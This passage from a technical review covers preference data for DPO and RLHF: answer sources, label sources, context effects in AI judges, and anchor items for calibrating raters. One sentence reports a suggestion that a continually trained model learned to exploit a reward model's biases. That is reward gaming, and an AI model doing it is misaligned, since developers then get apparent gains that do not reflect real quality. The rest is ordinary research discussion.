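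The mathematics allows a model to become better than the chosen answers, although Pan and colleagues think a large improvement beyond them is unlikely. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, they show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the frequencies of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the rejected bookings come from the starting model:

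| Booking | Starting model and rejected bookings | Chosen bookings | Best policy if β = 1 | Best policy if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong day | 40% | 20% | 20% | Almost 0% |
| Right train, no warning | 40% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Right train with warning | 20% | 30% | 30% | 76% |

With β at 1, the model only learns to match the chosen bookings. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue for a ceiling. With β at 0.1, a more typical value, the model gives the warning far more often than the chosen bookings did. Training usually stops well before it reaches this solution, but the example shows how a model can learn more than imitation from a difference in frequency. Coverage also matters, because the formula can't favor a kind of booking that never appears in the data.

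### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

The size of the gap can also be misleading if the two answers differ in irrelevant ways. An answer with a refund warning might also contain emojis, and DPO would then reward both. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that divides the difference in quality by the total difference between the answers:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5)/(e + p + 1).

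Here r is the difference between the two answers' scores from the reward model ArmoRM, e is the number of small text edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p is the difference between the answers' log probabilities under the starting model. A pair does well on this measure if one answer is much better but the two are otherwise alike.

Huang and Goyal trained three small models on several kinds of answer pairs. A dataset's average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat started with a win rate of 12.6%. Training on pairs of its own answers raised the rate to 22.4%, while training on pairs with one answer each from two other models, Gemma and Mistral, raised it to only 14.1%.

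That comparison favors the model's own answers, because Huang and Goyal selected the best and worst of five for those pairs but sampled only one answer each from Gemma and Mistral. When they selected pairs with a high DCRM from a larger pool, training on the Gemma and Mistral pairs raised LLaMA-2 to 16.8%, still well below the result with its own answers. For a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2, the same selection gave nearly equal results for the two kinds of pairs, at 24.5% and 24.8%.

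DCRM may also explain why labeling answers by which model wrote them worked for Geng and colleagues but not for Huang and Goyal. When Huang and Goyal always chose Gemma's answer over Mistral's, LLaMA-3.2's score fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. Gemma and Mistral have different styles, and the trained model picked up some of the differences. Geng and colleagues paired models from the same family, whose answers probably differed less in style.

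### Own answers, other answers and mixtures

Whether a model should learn from its own answers seems to depend on how good it already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared one round of DPO on each model's own answers with one round on UltraFeedback answers. A reward model called PairRM chose the winner in every pair, including the UltraFeedback pairs that already had labels. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval:

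| Model | Before this round | After other models' answers | After its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, already trained on other models' answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained about three times as much from its own answers as from other answers. Zephyr gained less than half as much at first, but much more once it had trained on other models' answers. Phi-2, the weakest model, got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers.

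Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what evaluators prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. This explanation fits the table, but it partly restates the results, because they define the first stage as the one in which other models' answers work better. The idea is more useful because they also propose a way to identify a model's stage in advance.

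Which answers work better for training also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers worked better than training on UltraFeedback answers by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but worse by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. This may be because a model needs training on its own errors to correct its arithmetic, but can learn from other models' answers to write kinds of stories it would never produce by itself.

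Li and Khashabi then combined the two sources in equal parts without increasing the number of pairs. On AlpacaEval, Tulu-3-8B-SFT reached 20.6% with the mixture, compared with 15.2% with its own answers and 14.2% with other answers. Llama-3.1 reached 29.4%, 27.3% and 27.9%, in the same order. Variety alone doesn't explain the benefit, because prompting Llama for more diverse answers or sampling them more randomly gave worse results. Skywork supplied all the labels, so mixing can help even if raters don't see answers from both sources in the same queue.

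Other studies also favor some mixing. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding the model's own answers to a dataset made entirely of other models' answers improved results. AI judges chose the winning answers. *AIR* (2025) paired one of the model's own answers with each of four outside answers. This scored 1.38 points higher than using only outside answers and 2.56 points higher than using only the model's own, with the same distribution of gaps in each set.

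Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report the opposite result in *CROCO*. They used Skywork to select pairs from 64 answers per prompt and trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on either its own answers or those of aya-3B. EuroLLM's scores on language tests rose by up to 3.6 points when it trained on its own answers. When it trained on aya-3B's, they rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. They conclude that the source of the answers matters, not their quality.

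The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The smaller aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM in all seven languages, so its answers were probably worse as well as unfamiliar. The difference is also small when one model trains on all the languages together. EuroLLM then gained about 0.4 points on average from its own answers and 0.2 from aya-3B's, and aya-3B's answers worked better for Danish and Italian. A fairer test would use answers from another model of similar ability.

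### Instability when a model relies on itself

Training on fresh answers can also produce little improvement. For the Danish tests, Zhang and colleagues compared training on a fixed set of EuroLLM's answers with training on new answers generated as the model changed. The fixed set gave a lasting gain of about 0.6 points, while continual sampling stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied much more. They suggest that the continually trained model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. Continual sampling may also have done worse because it had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from, while the fixed set had 64.

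A fixed evaluator is consistent but can still be wrong. If Skywork slightly overrates long answers, training on its ratings will make the model's answers longer each round, and Skywork will overrate those too. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem with noisy labels, where the updated model carries mistakes from one round into the next. To address this, it combines policies from several rounds instead of relying only on the latest.

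Cyclic preferences can make training unstable even if every label is accurate. Suppose evaluators as a group prefer brief answers to friendly ones, friendly answers to detailed ones, and detailed answers to brief ones. A model that gives mostly brief answers will learn to give detailed ones, then friendly ones, then brief ones again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) simulated repeated DPO with 118 sets of cyclic preferences derived from a public dataset. The policy swung more widely when updates were larger or when more of the data came from the current policy. But cycles were rare, since another 4,924 sets had a consistent order.

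The simulated preferences in these experiments never changed, so the experiments did not test what happens when raters' priorities shift with what they have been reading. Raters might value detail after many terse answers and brevity after many long ones. A model trained on their feedback could then cycle between terse and long answers, even if each rater ranked answers consistently at any one time.

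Pan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a model's own answers can make training unstable. Mixing in older or outside answers may reduce this risk, and the model's own answers made up only 10% or 20% of their mixtures. Taking 10% of the data from the model raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

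### Who supplied the labels

The source of the labels determines whether an experiment could have detected a shift in standards:

| Study | What decided which answer was better | Could earlier answers have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | People | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Li and Khashabi, Zhang and colleagues | Skywork reward models | No |
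| Sun and colleagues | PairRM | No |
| Huang and Goyal | ArmoRM, or a fixed ranking of two models | No |
| Geng and colleagues, main experiment | The size of the model that wrote the answer | No |
| *Tulu 3* | AI judges | Not if they judged each prompt separately |

The studies with fixed labels are good evidence that the choice of answers affects training by itself. So a developer who sees a model improve after collecting new human comparisons can't conclude that the raters became more discerning. These studies also don't show that raters' standards stay constant, because they left raters out.

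Some studies also removed labels that might have contained a context effect. Sun and colleagues, for example, discarded UltraFeedback's original choices and had PairRM make new ones. Relabeling can change many of the choices in a dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the choices in four of them. Those datasets include labels from people and from AI judges. Some of the disagreement probably comes from nearly identical answers or the reward model's errors, so the disagreement rate doesn't measure how much context affected the original labels.

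Whether labels come from a fixed reward model or from people matters most when a developer mixes old and new answers. In a simple method Lambert describes, the developer pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. The answers can come from different months if a fixed reward model rated them, but a person might have rated an old answer highly only because it appeared among poor ones.

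In the range-frequency example, this was enough to give an item of quality 50 a slightly higher rating than one of quality 75. If both were answers to the same prompt, the developer would label the worse answer as chosen, and DPO would train the model away from its better answer.

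## The same effects in AI judges

Unlike a human rater, an AI judge has no access to the items it scored earlier unless they are in its prompt. If each booking arrives in a fresh prompt, the judge scores the thousandth with no record of how good or bad the first 999 were.

In practice, the judge's context often includes items besides the one it is scoring. Many developers put several items into one prompt so that they pay for the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. Others run one long conversation, so the judge's earlier verdicts remain in its context. A prompt can also include the score that an earlier draft received, or scored examples that show how to use the scale.

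### Batches of random items

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a model's verdict on an item depends on the other items in the prompt. They used nine models with downloadable weights. Five were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen3 and one each of Gemma-4, Granite-3.3 and GLM-4. The other four were larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma-4 and GLM-4, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. All nine judged whether online comments were harmful and whether students' short science answers were correct. The small models also rated reviews from one to five stars. Each task had 2,000 items, which the models judged both one at a time and in prompts of 25, using three random arrangements.

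Moving the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the small models' decisions about comments and science answers, and 6% to 15% of the larger models' decisions. Qwen3-4B, for example, graded one student's answer "correct" when the answer was shown alone, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instructions, changed at most 4% to 8% of the small models' decisions. Star ratings were easier, and new batches changed only 3% to 4% of the decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars.

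To find out why scores vary between batches, Xie and Alanwar changed some aspects of a batch while keeping others fixed. Shuffling a batch changes the order of the items and each item's position, but not which items share the prompt. If scores vary more when the other items are also new, the extra variation comes from which items share the prompt. For the small models, the order of the other items accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation between batches, the item's own position for 9% to 32%, and which items shared the prompt for 15% on average. In a more precise experiment, which ran every batch in nine orders, this last share was 11% to 22%.

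These results don't establish contrast or assimilation, because the neighbors were random and the experiment didn't compare good neighbors with bad ones. The effect of which items share a prompt could come from the items' quality, topic, or length.

Xie and Alanwar also stopped the small models just before a verdict and edited the text the models had read or written so far. Replacing the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighboring texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. So both the neighboring texts and the judge's own earlier verdicts affect its decisions. This is hard to show in people, because nobody can edit a rater's memory of one and leave the other alone. These figures include changes in either direction, though, so they don't show whether the judge moved toward its earlier verdicts or away from them.

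### Why small shifts change many decisions

Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 bookings a score out of 100 and passes those that get at least 70. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The batch a booking lands in shifts its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 1 point.

If the judge scores every booking in two different batches, a booking's two scores differ by 1.13 points on average. A decision changes when the pass mark falls between the two scores. Near the pass mark, there are about 40 bookings per point on the scale, so about 1.13 × 40, or 45, of the 1,000 decisions change. Yet the batch accounts for only 1% of the variance in scores, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99.

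When half the items pass, the general formula is

share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D)/π,

where D is the share of the variance that comes from context. A D of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% changes 14.4%. Averaging has less effect on decisions than on scores for the same reason. If the judge averages each booking's score over four independent batches, the variance from context falls by three-quarters, but the number of changed decisions only halves.

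A standard accuracy check can easily miss this. Xie and Alanwar measured how well the small models' scores separated items that people had labeled differently, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Batching changed the result by −0.033 to +0.010, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably have approved batching.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. When the small models judged each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict, 52% to 60% of the changes between two batches remained. Voting averages over order and position, but each item still shares a prompt with the same other items. The 15 translation raters who all saw one fixed order had a similar problem.

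Voting over different random batches also averages over the effects of the other items in each batch. Even so, the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Part of the difference arises because batching changes how strict a judge is overall. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% in batches. After Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that batches flagged as many items as single prompts did, 7.9% to 13.5% of decisions still differed.

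Judging each item in a fresh prompt keeps other items from affecting the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the single-item and majority verdicts disagreed, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time.

### Good and bad neighbors

An experimenter has to control the neighbors' quality to distinguish contrast from assimilation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to score from 0 to 3 how well passages answered a search query. The passages of interest all had a human score of 2 and came after passages in the same prompt that people had scored either 3 or 0.

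GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the same passages lower scores when they followed highly relevant ones, a contrast effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches. In the longest, it gave slightly higher scores after highly relevant passages (p = 0.049). These models are several generations old, and even two sizes of Llama 2 behaved differently, so the results are a poor guide to how current judges behave.

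Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tested newer models on a yes/no task. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini decided from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in five literature reviews, either one paper at a time or in random batches of 20. The table shows how batching changed the share of papers they included:

| Relevant papers in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
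|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

Llama's results look like a contrast effect. It included more papers when most of the others in the batch were irrelevant, much as people called more dots blue when most were purple. But the reviews also had different topics and criteria, and only one had a balanced mix. Random changes to Llama's decisions would raise the share of included papers in any review where most papers were excluded to begin with, but they can't explain the result in the balanced review, where batching changed 26.7% of its decisions, nearly all from "include" to "exclude". A cleaner test would put papers from one review into batches with different shares of relevant papers.

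Telling the models the true share of relevant papers didn't correct the shift. It changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions.

In *AMEL* (2026), Temkit tested how the mix of earlier verdicts in a conversation affects a model's next one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Before each test item, the conversation contained 5 to 50 other items with verdicts that were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of cases, this history changed the verdict that the model usually gave in a fresh prompt. The average effect was about twice as large for the items the model had judged least consistently in fresh prompts, and it was no larger after 50 items than after five.

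Temkit's experiment is good evidence that history affects verdicts, but not of the direction of the effect. Temkit concludes that verdicts move toward the majority in the history, especially when the majority is "no", which would be assimilation. The paper's numbers conflict with this, because its formula gives a positive score to a move toward the majority, yet the average score after mostly "no" histories is negative. In a follow-up on code with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, "yes" became more likely after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. The experiment also couldn't separate the influence of the earlier items from that of their verdicts, because bad items came with "no" and good ones with "yes".

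### Scores from an earlier judgment

A judge may also see a score for an earlier version of the same item, for example when an agent revises its work until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a random "prior score", always below 4. These are the changes compared with a prompt that had no such information:

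| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The acceptance figures for the last two models are within the margin of error. Gemma's result again shows the effect of a pass mark, since a drop of only 0.07 points on a five-point scale lowered its acceptance by nearly six points.

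This looks like anchoring on the earlier score, but the prompt was also changed to describe the text as a revision and give an attempt number. A judge might mark a text down simply because it has already failed. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so general strictness would produce the same result as assimilation toward those scores.

If anchoring occurs, a prior score of 3.9 should lead to a higher rating than a prior score of 1. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts. The prediction held only for a summary, where each extra point in the prior score raised the rating by about 0.27 points. For a piece of creative writing, the size of the prior score made almost no difference, although the average rating was 4.36 with a prior score, compared with 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision and 5.00 with no extra information.

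Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, told three models built to return scores directly (Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider) that a previous automated judge had given a text either the top or the bottom rating. They kept the rest of the prompt the same. Across three tasks (rating humor, helpfulness and the relevance of summaries), all three models gave higher scores when told of the top rating than when told of the bottom one, by 0.8% to 19.1% of the scale's length.

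This is assimilation toward a claimed score, and it is only weak evidence about the effect of the quality mix, because the claim was about the text itself and not the texts around it. A genuine earlier rating would be evidence about the text, so a judge isn't always wrong to use one. Perplexity Decider shifted the most, although it gave identical scores when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a request unchanged, so a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on context.

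Asking the judge to ignore the earlier score has had mixed results. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on the summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Requiring step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages by whether they followed the rules. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. Leaving the earlier score out is simpler when the judge doesn't need it.

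### Scored examples

Some developers deliberately add context by showing the judge an answer with its score, much as audio researchers use anchor items. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried this with GPT-5.4, which scored four answers to each of about 1,700 questions. The judge was right only if the best answer got the highest score, with no tie:

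| Scored example in the prompt | Accuracy with one score per answer | Accuracy with the average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer to another type of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

An example improved accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points when the judge scored each answer once, but made almost no difference when it averaged eight scores. Lail and Markham think the example reduces random variation in scoring, which averaging removes anyway.

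They did vary the example's quality, but they reported only accuracy, not whether scores rose or fell. All four answers to a question followed the same example, so a shift that affected all four equally would not show up in the table. Such a shift would matter to a developer who compares scores across prompts with different examples or uses a fixed pass mark.

### What a fresh prompt resets

A developer can reset an AI judge between items, but can't reset a person who has spent the morning reading bad bookings. AI judges also don't get tired, so fatigue can't explain their context effects, though it might explain those of medical examiners. Resetting the judge for each item need not cost much more than judging items in batches. Xie and Alanwar point out that some providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less to reuse stored instructions, if the instructions are long enough and come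 before the item.

However, a judge that sees one item at a time may use the scale differently from one that can compare items. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), Marks and Vollberg asked GPT-5-nano and Kimi-K2.5 how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Doubling the amount made the rating about 12% to 15% stronger when each amount had its own prompt, but 83% to 97% stronger when all the amounts were in one prompt. Prompts that showed the model its own earlier ratings gave results in between.

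These ratings were of amounts of money, and the mix of amounts didn't vary, so they are only an analogy for judging quality. But if AI judges treat answers the same way, scoring each answer in a separate prompt could make a good answer hard to tell from an excellent one, even though neither score depends on earlier answers.

A fresh prompt also doesn't change the standard the judge learned in training. If the judge consistently excuses a missing refund warning, averaging eight of its scores won't correct that, whereas a group of human raters may include both strict and lenient people.

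## Choosing which behavior to show evaluators

A developer who controls what evaluators see has three aims, and they conflict. The labels should cover what the current policy does, including its latest mistakes. They should separate answers that are close in quality. Scores from different weeks should also be comparable, so that the developer can tell whether the model has improved. Each aim calls for a different quality mix:

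| Aim | Mix that serves it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cover current behavior | A random sample of the model's current outputs | The mix improves with the model, so raters' standards may shift |
| Separate close alternatives | Answers of similar quality, mostly good ones once the model is good | Scores are hard to compare with other sets, and serious failures rarely appear |
| Keep scores comparable | The same wide mix in every session | Many labels go to mistakes the model no longer makes |

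The third aim matters much more to a developer who reports an average score or a failure rate than to one who only needs to know which of two answers is better.

### A sampling plan for an improving agent

One compromise is to have raters judge mostly current outputs and to use a small, repeated set of other items to measure how their standards change. Most parts of the plan proposed below have precedents, but the combination is untested.

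Suppose 15 raters each judge 100 train bookings a week. Eighty are a random sample of the agent's bookings from that week. The other 20 are anchor items, four at each of five quality levels, ranging from a booking for a train that doesn't exist to a faultless one. The anchor items are drawn from a pool of 60, so each returns about every three weeks. If raters saw the same 20 every week, they might repeat old scores from memory, which would hide a change in their standards.

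Most of the behavior shown to evaluators comes from the current policy, because a reward model gives useful judgments only on behavior close to that policy's. DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) notes this limit in its work on a simulated robot that follows instructions in a virtual house.

Translation researchers already mix calibration items into the real translations that raters score. For *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a speech and text translation system, the researchers used each rater group's average score on these items to adjust that group's scores.

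Each rater also gets a separate random order. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) used separate orders for its three raters so that tiredness would not affect the same recordings for all of them. Separate orders also let the effects of neighboring items average out across raters, which could not happen for the 15 translation raters who shared one order. They don't remove the effect of the overall mix, because every order contains the same proportions of good and bad work.

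The anchor items are meant to show how far evaluators' standards have moved, but they don't keep the mix of quality in the queue steady. If the average quality of the agent's bookings rises from 34 to 66 and the anchors average 50, the average of the whole queue still rises from about 37 to 63, because the anchors offset only a fifth of the change.

The tasks people set can change with the agent's ability. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind, 2022) reports that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which inflated those agents' success rates. To avoid this, the researchers used a fixed set of 160 recorded situations. The agent takes over partway through each one, and people later watch a recording of what it did and mark success or failure. A travel company could likewise draw some of the 80 bookings from a fixed set of requests. This would keep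 those tasks constant, but evaluators' standards could still change.

Finally, the developer records what each rater saw, in what order and when. Metz and colleagues' proposed format for storing feedback includes a timestamp and a user ID. The log should also include items the rater viewed without scoring, the version of the instructions, and any corrections the rater received. Without these, nobody can later tell whether ratings changed because of the other items the rater saw or because of new instructions. With an AI judge, the developer can avoid most of this problem by having it score each item in a fresh prompt.

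The share of raters' time that anchor items take up depends on how much else each rater scores. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) studied a translation competition in which every rater scored a shared set of about 100 sentences. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 others, so the shared set was 11% of the work. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 others, so the share was under 3%.

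Repeated scoring also goes against the advice in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which recommends one rating per item when the budget is fixed, because more items give a better ranking of systems. One rating each is reasonable for the 80 current bookings, but the anchors are useful only if many raters score them repeatedly.

### Linking sessions with anchor items

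Suppose two anchor items average 2.0 and 4.0 in one session, and 1.5 and 3.9 in a later one. The gap between them has grown from 2.0 to 2.4, so the line that converts earlier scores (x) into later ones (y) has a slope of 1.2. It must also turn 2.0 into 1.5, which gives

y = 1.2x − 0.9.

An earlier score of 3.0 becomes 2.7, so a booking with a raw score of 3.0 in the later session is 0.3 points better than one with the same raw score in the earlier session.

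Errors in the anchor averages carry over into the converted scores. If each later average has a standard error of 0.1, the converted 3.0 has a standard error of about 0.07. The standard error of a converted 5.0 is about 0.16, because it lies beyond the better anchor. The anchors should therefore be close to both ends of the quality range.

A simpler method shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) used it in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* to compare scores from raters who judged different languages. Every rater also scored the same 1,000 English sentence pairs. If the agreed average for that set was 3.0 and a rater's average was 3.2, the method subtracted 0.2 from all of that rater's scores.

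Licht and colleagues also tried a linear correction, with human translations as the second fixed point. Across 14 languages, the correlation with an automatic quality measure was 0.80 for raw scores, 0.85 after the shift and 0.84 after the linear correction. Both corrections improved the correlation, but the automatic measure is too crude to show which is better.

Correcting each rater separately can add more noise than it removes. If repeat scores of the same anchor item vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average change over one rater's 20 anchors has a standard error of about 0.32 points, because both the earlier and the later scores vary. The average change across all 15 raters has a standard error of about 0.08 points if their errors are independent. A single correction for the whole group is safer when all the raters have been reading the same model's output and their scores have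 probably shifted in the same direction.

A straight-line correction can fail when the skew of the quality mix changes. In the earlier range-frequency example, the item of quality 10 scored 1 and the item of quality 90 scored 5 in both the mostly poor and the mostly good set. The item of quality 50 scored 3.67 in one set and 2.33 in the other. A line through the first two items is y = x, so it changes no scores and leaves the 1.33-point error for the third. Zieliński's listeners likewise agreed about the best and worst recordings but not the middling one.

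Anchor items in the middle of the range reveal the problem, and a line that bends at each of them corrects part of it. The anchors should include some borderline items. Licht and colleagues chose sentence pairs whose scores earlier raters had agreed on, which gives a stable reference. But context tends to affect clear cases least, so if all the anchors are clear cases, they could miss a shift that changes many real scores.

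Many projects instead standardize scores by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If they do this separately for each week, every week's average becomes zero, however much the model has improved. Knowles and Lo found a related problem when the competition's scores were standardized one batch at a time. The rank correlation between a rater's original and adjusted scores fell as low as 0.76, because the same original score became a higher adjusted score in a batch of weak translations. They suggest taking the average and standard deviation from the shared set, so that differences in the translations aren't mistaken for differences in raters' strictness.

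Standardizing shifts and rescales each rater's scores, but it can't make raters use the scale in the same way. On the same 100 English–Japanese sentences, one rater gave 53 scores between 98 and 100 and put nearly all the others in two tight clusters. In another case, a rater used only the five values from 83 to 87. Shifting and rescaling can't turn one of these patterns into the other.

The raters in that competition seemed to use the scale the same way on the shared set as on their other work. But nobody deliberately changed the quality of what they saw, and Knowles and Lo leave open whether raters adjust when it does change. The reason for repeating anchor items every week is that a set scored only once, at the start, could not detect such an adjustment.

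### When successes or failures are rare

If nearly every item gets the same label, each label carries little information. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's researchers point out that an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts before an evaluator sees a success. The information in a yes/no label is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

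where p is the share of successes. This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and about 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 does. The researchers therefore trained the agent to imitate people before collecting feedback to improve it. Their best agent then succeeded in 59% of live interactions, which would give an evaluator plenty of both outcomes.

When the behavior shown is good, failures become rare. Raters judged 93% of the episodes between two people successful, so a model trained to predict their labels could have been 93% accurate by always predicting success. The researchers put equal numbers of successes and failures into each training batch. They also measured accuracy separately on successes and failures and averaged the two results. This balancing could not affect the raters' standards because it happened after the labeling.

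DeepMind showed raters a mix of behavior for its 2022 reward model. Some recordings showed two people working together, mostly well. Others showed a person with an agent, or with an agent and a second person who took over when the agent failed. Raters marked moments of progress or regression in about 365,000 recordings. The researchers then created artificial examples of failure by pairing recordings with the wrong instruction or the wrong spoken reply. The reward model learned from these examples without raters having to watch them.

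The agent trained with this reward model succeeded in 89% of live interactions, significantly more than an agent trained only by imitation. That comparison doesn't show how much the mixture contributed, or whether it changed the raters' standards. In a smaller test on building towers, the team collected 55,000 recordings of a first agent and 66,000 of its successor, and trained the second reward model on both batches. Performance on a fixed set of scenarios rose each time, but pooling the batches is safe only if raters applied much the same standards to both.

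Artificial failures are less useful when the real ones are subtle. The alternative, called enrichment, is to show raters more suspected failures than a random sample would contain. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 bookings, and an automatic check marks 500 as suspicious. If 40% of the suspicious bookings and 1% of the other 9,500 are failures, the overall failure rate is 2.95%. A random sample of 500 bookings would contain about 15 failures, while a sample of 250 suspicious bookings and 250 others would contain about 102.

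The failure rate in the enriched sample is 20.5%, which is far too high. To recover the true rate, the developer weights each group by its share of all bookings:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%.

The reweighted estimate is sensitive to labeling errors. Each booking in the second group stands for 38 others, so one wrong label there moves the estimated rate by 0.38 points. The estimate's standard error is 0.62 points, only slightly lower than the 0.76 from a random sample of the same size. Enrichment is mainly a way to get more failures for training, but it finds few of the kinds that the automatic check misses.

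It also changes the raters' context, because one booking in five is now a failure instead of one in 34. If this makes raters excuse a fifth of the failures they would otherwise have marked, they report failure rates of 32% and 0.8% in the two groups, and the weighted total is 2.36%. The weights don't correct for this change in judgment, because they adjust only for which bookings raters saw.

Correcting the judgments takes items with known answers. If raters in the same queue catch a share H of known failures and wrongly flag a share F of known acceptable bookings, then

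true rate = (reported rate − F)/(H − F).

With H at 80% and F at zero, the correction brings the reported 2.36% back to 2.95%. The correction is sensitive to F when failures are rare. If raters also flagged 1% of acceptable bookings, they would report 3.33%, and a developer who assumed that F was zero would get a corrected rate of 4.2% instead of 2.95%. The known items must also be about as hard to judge as the real ones.

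A developer with enough raters could avoid the problem by splitting them into two groups. One group would rate random samples to measure the failure rate, and the other would rate enriched samples to train the reward model. Both groups would also score the same anchor items. This too is a proposal, and labels from the enriched samples could still teach the reward model a more lenient standard.

### Training, written standards and known answers

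Training evaluators can change how they judge behavior. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to compare two routes in a delivery game by one of two rules. One rule adds up the points earned along the route. The other measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available, so it doesn't penalize a driver for starting in a bad position.

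People were randomly assigned to groups of ten, and each person compared 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought choices closer to the intended rule (p < 0.01). The question also differed between groups, which may explain part of the effect. Changing only the question had this effect for some rules but not others.

More consistent choices did not always produce a better reward model. Training people in the second rule led to reward models that more often produced near-optimal driving, while training them in the first led to comparatively poor reward models. When people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the first rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the second was too tiring. The experiment shows that instruction can change people's standards, but it doesn't show whether instruction can keep those standards steady as the mix of quality changes, because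 no participant saw the mix change.

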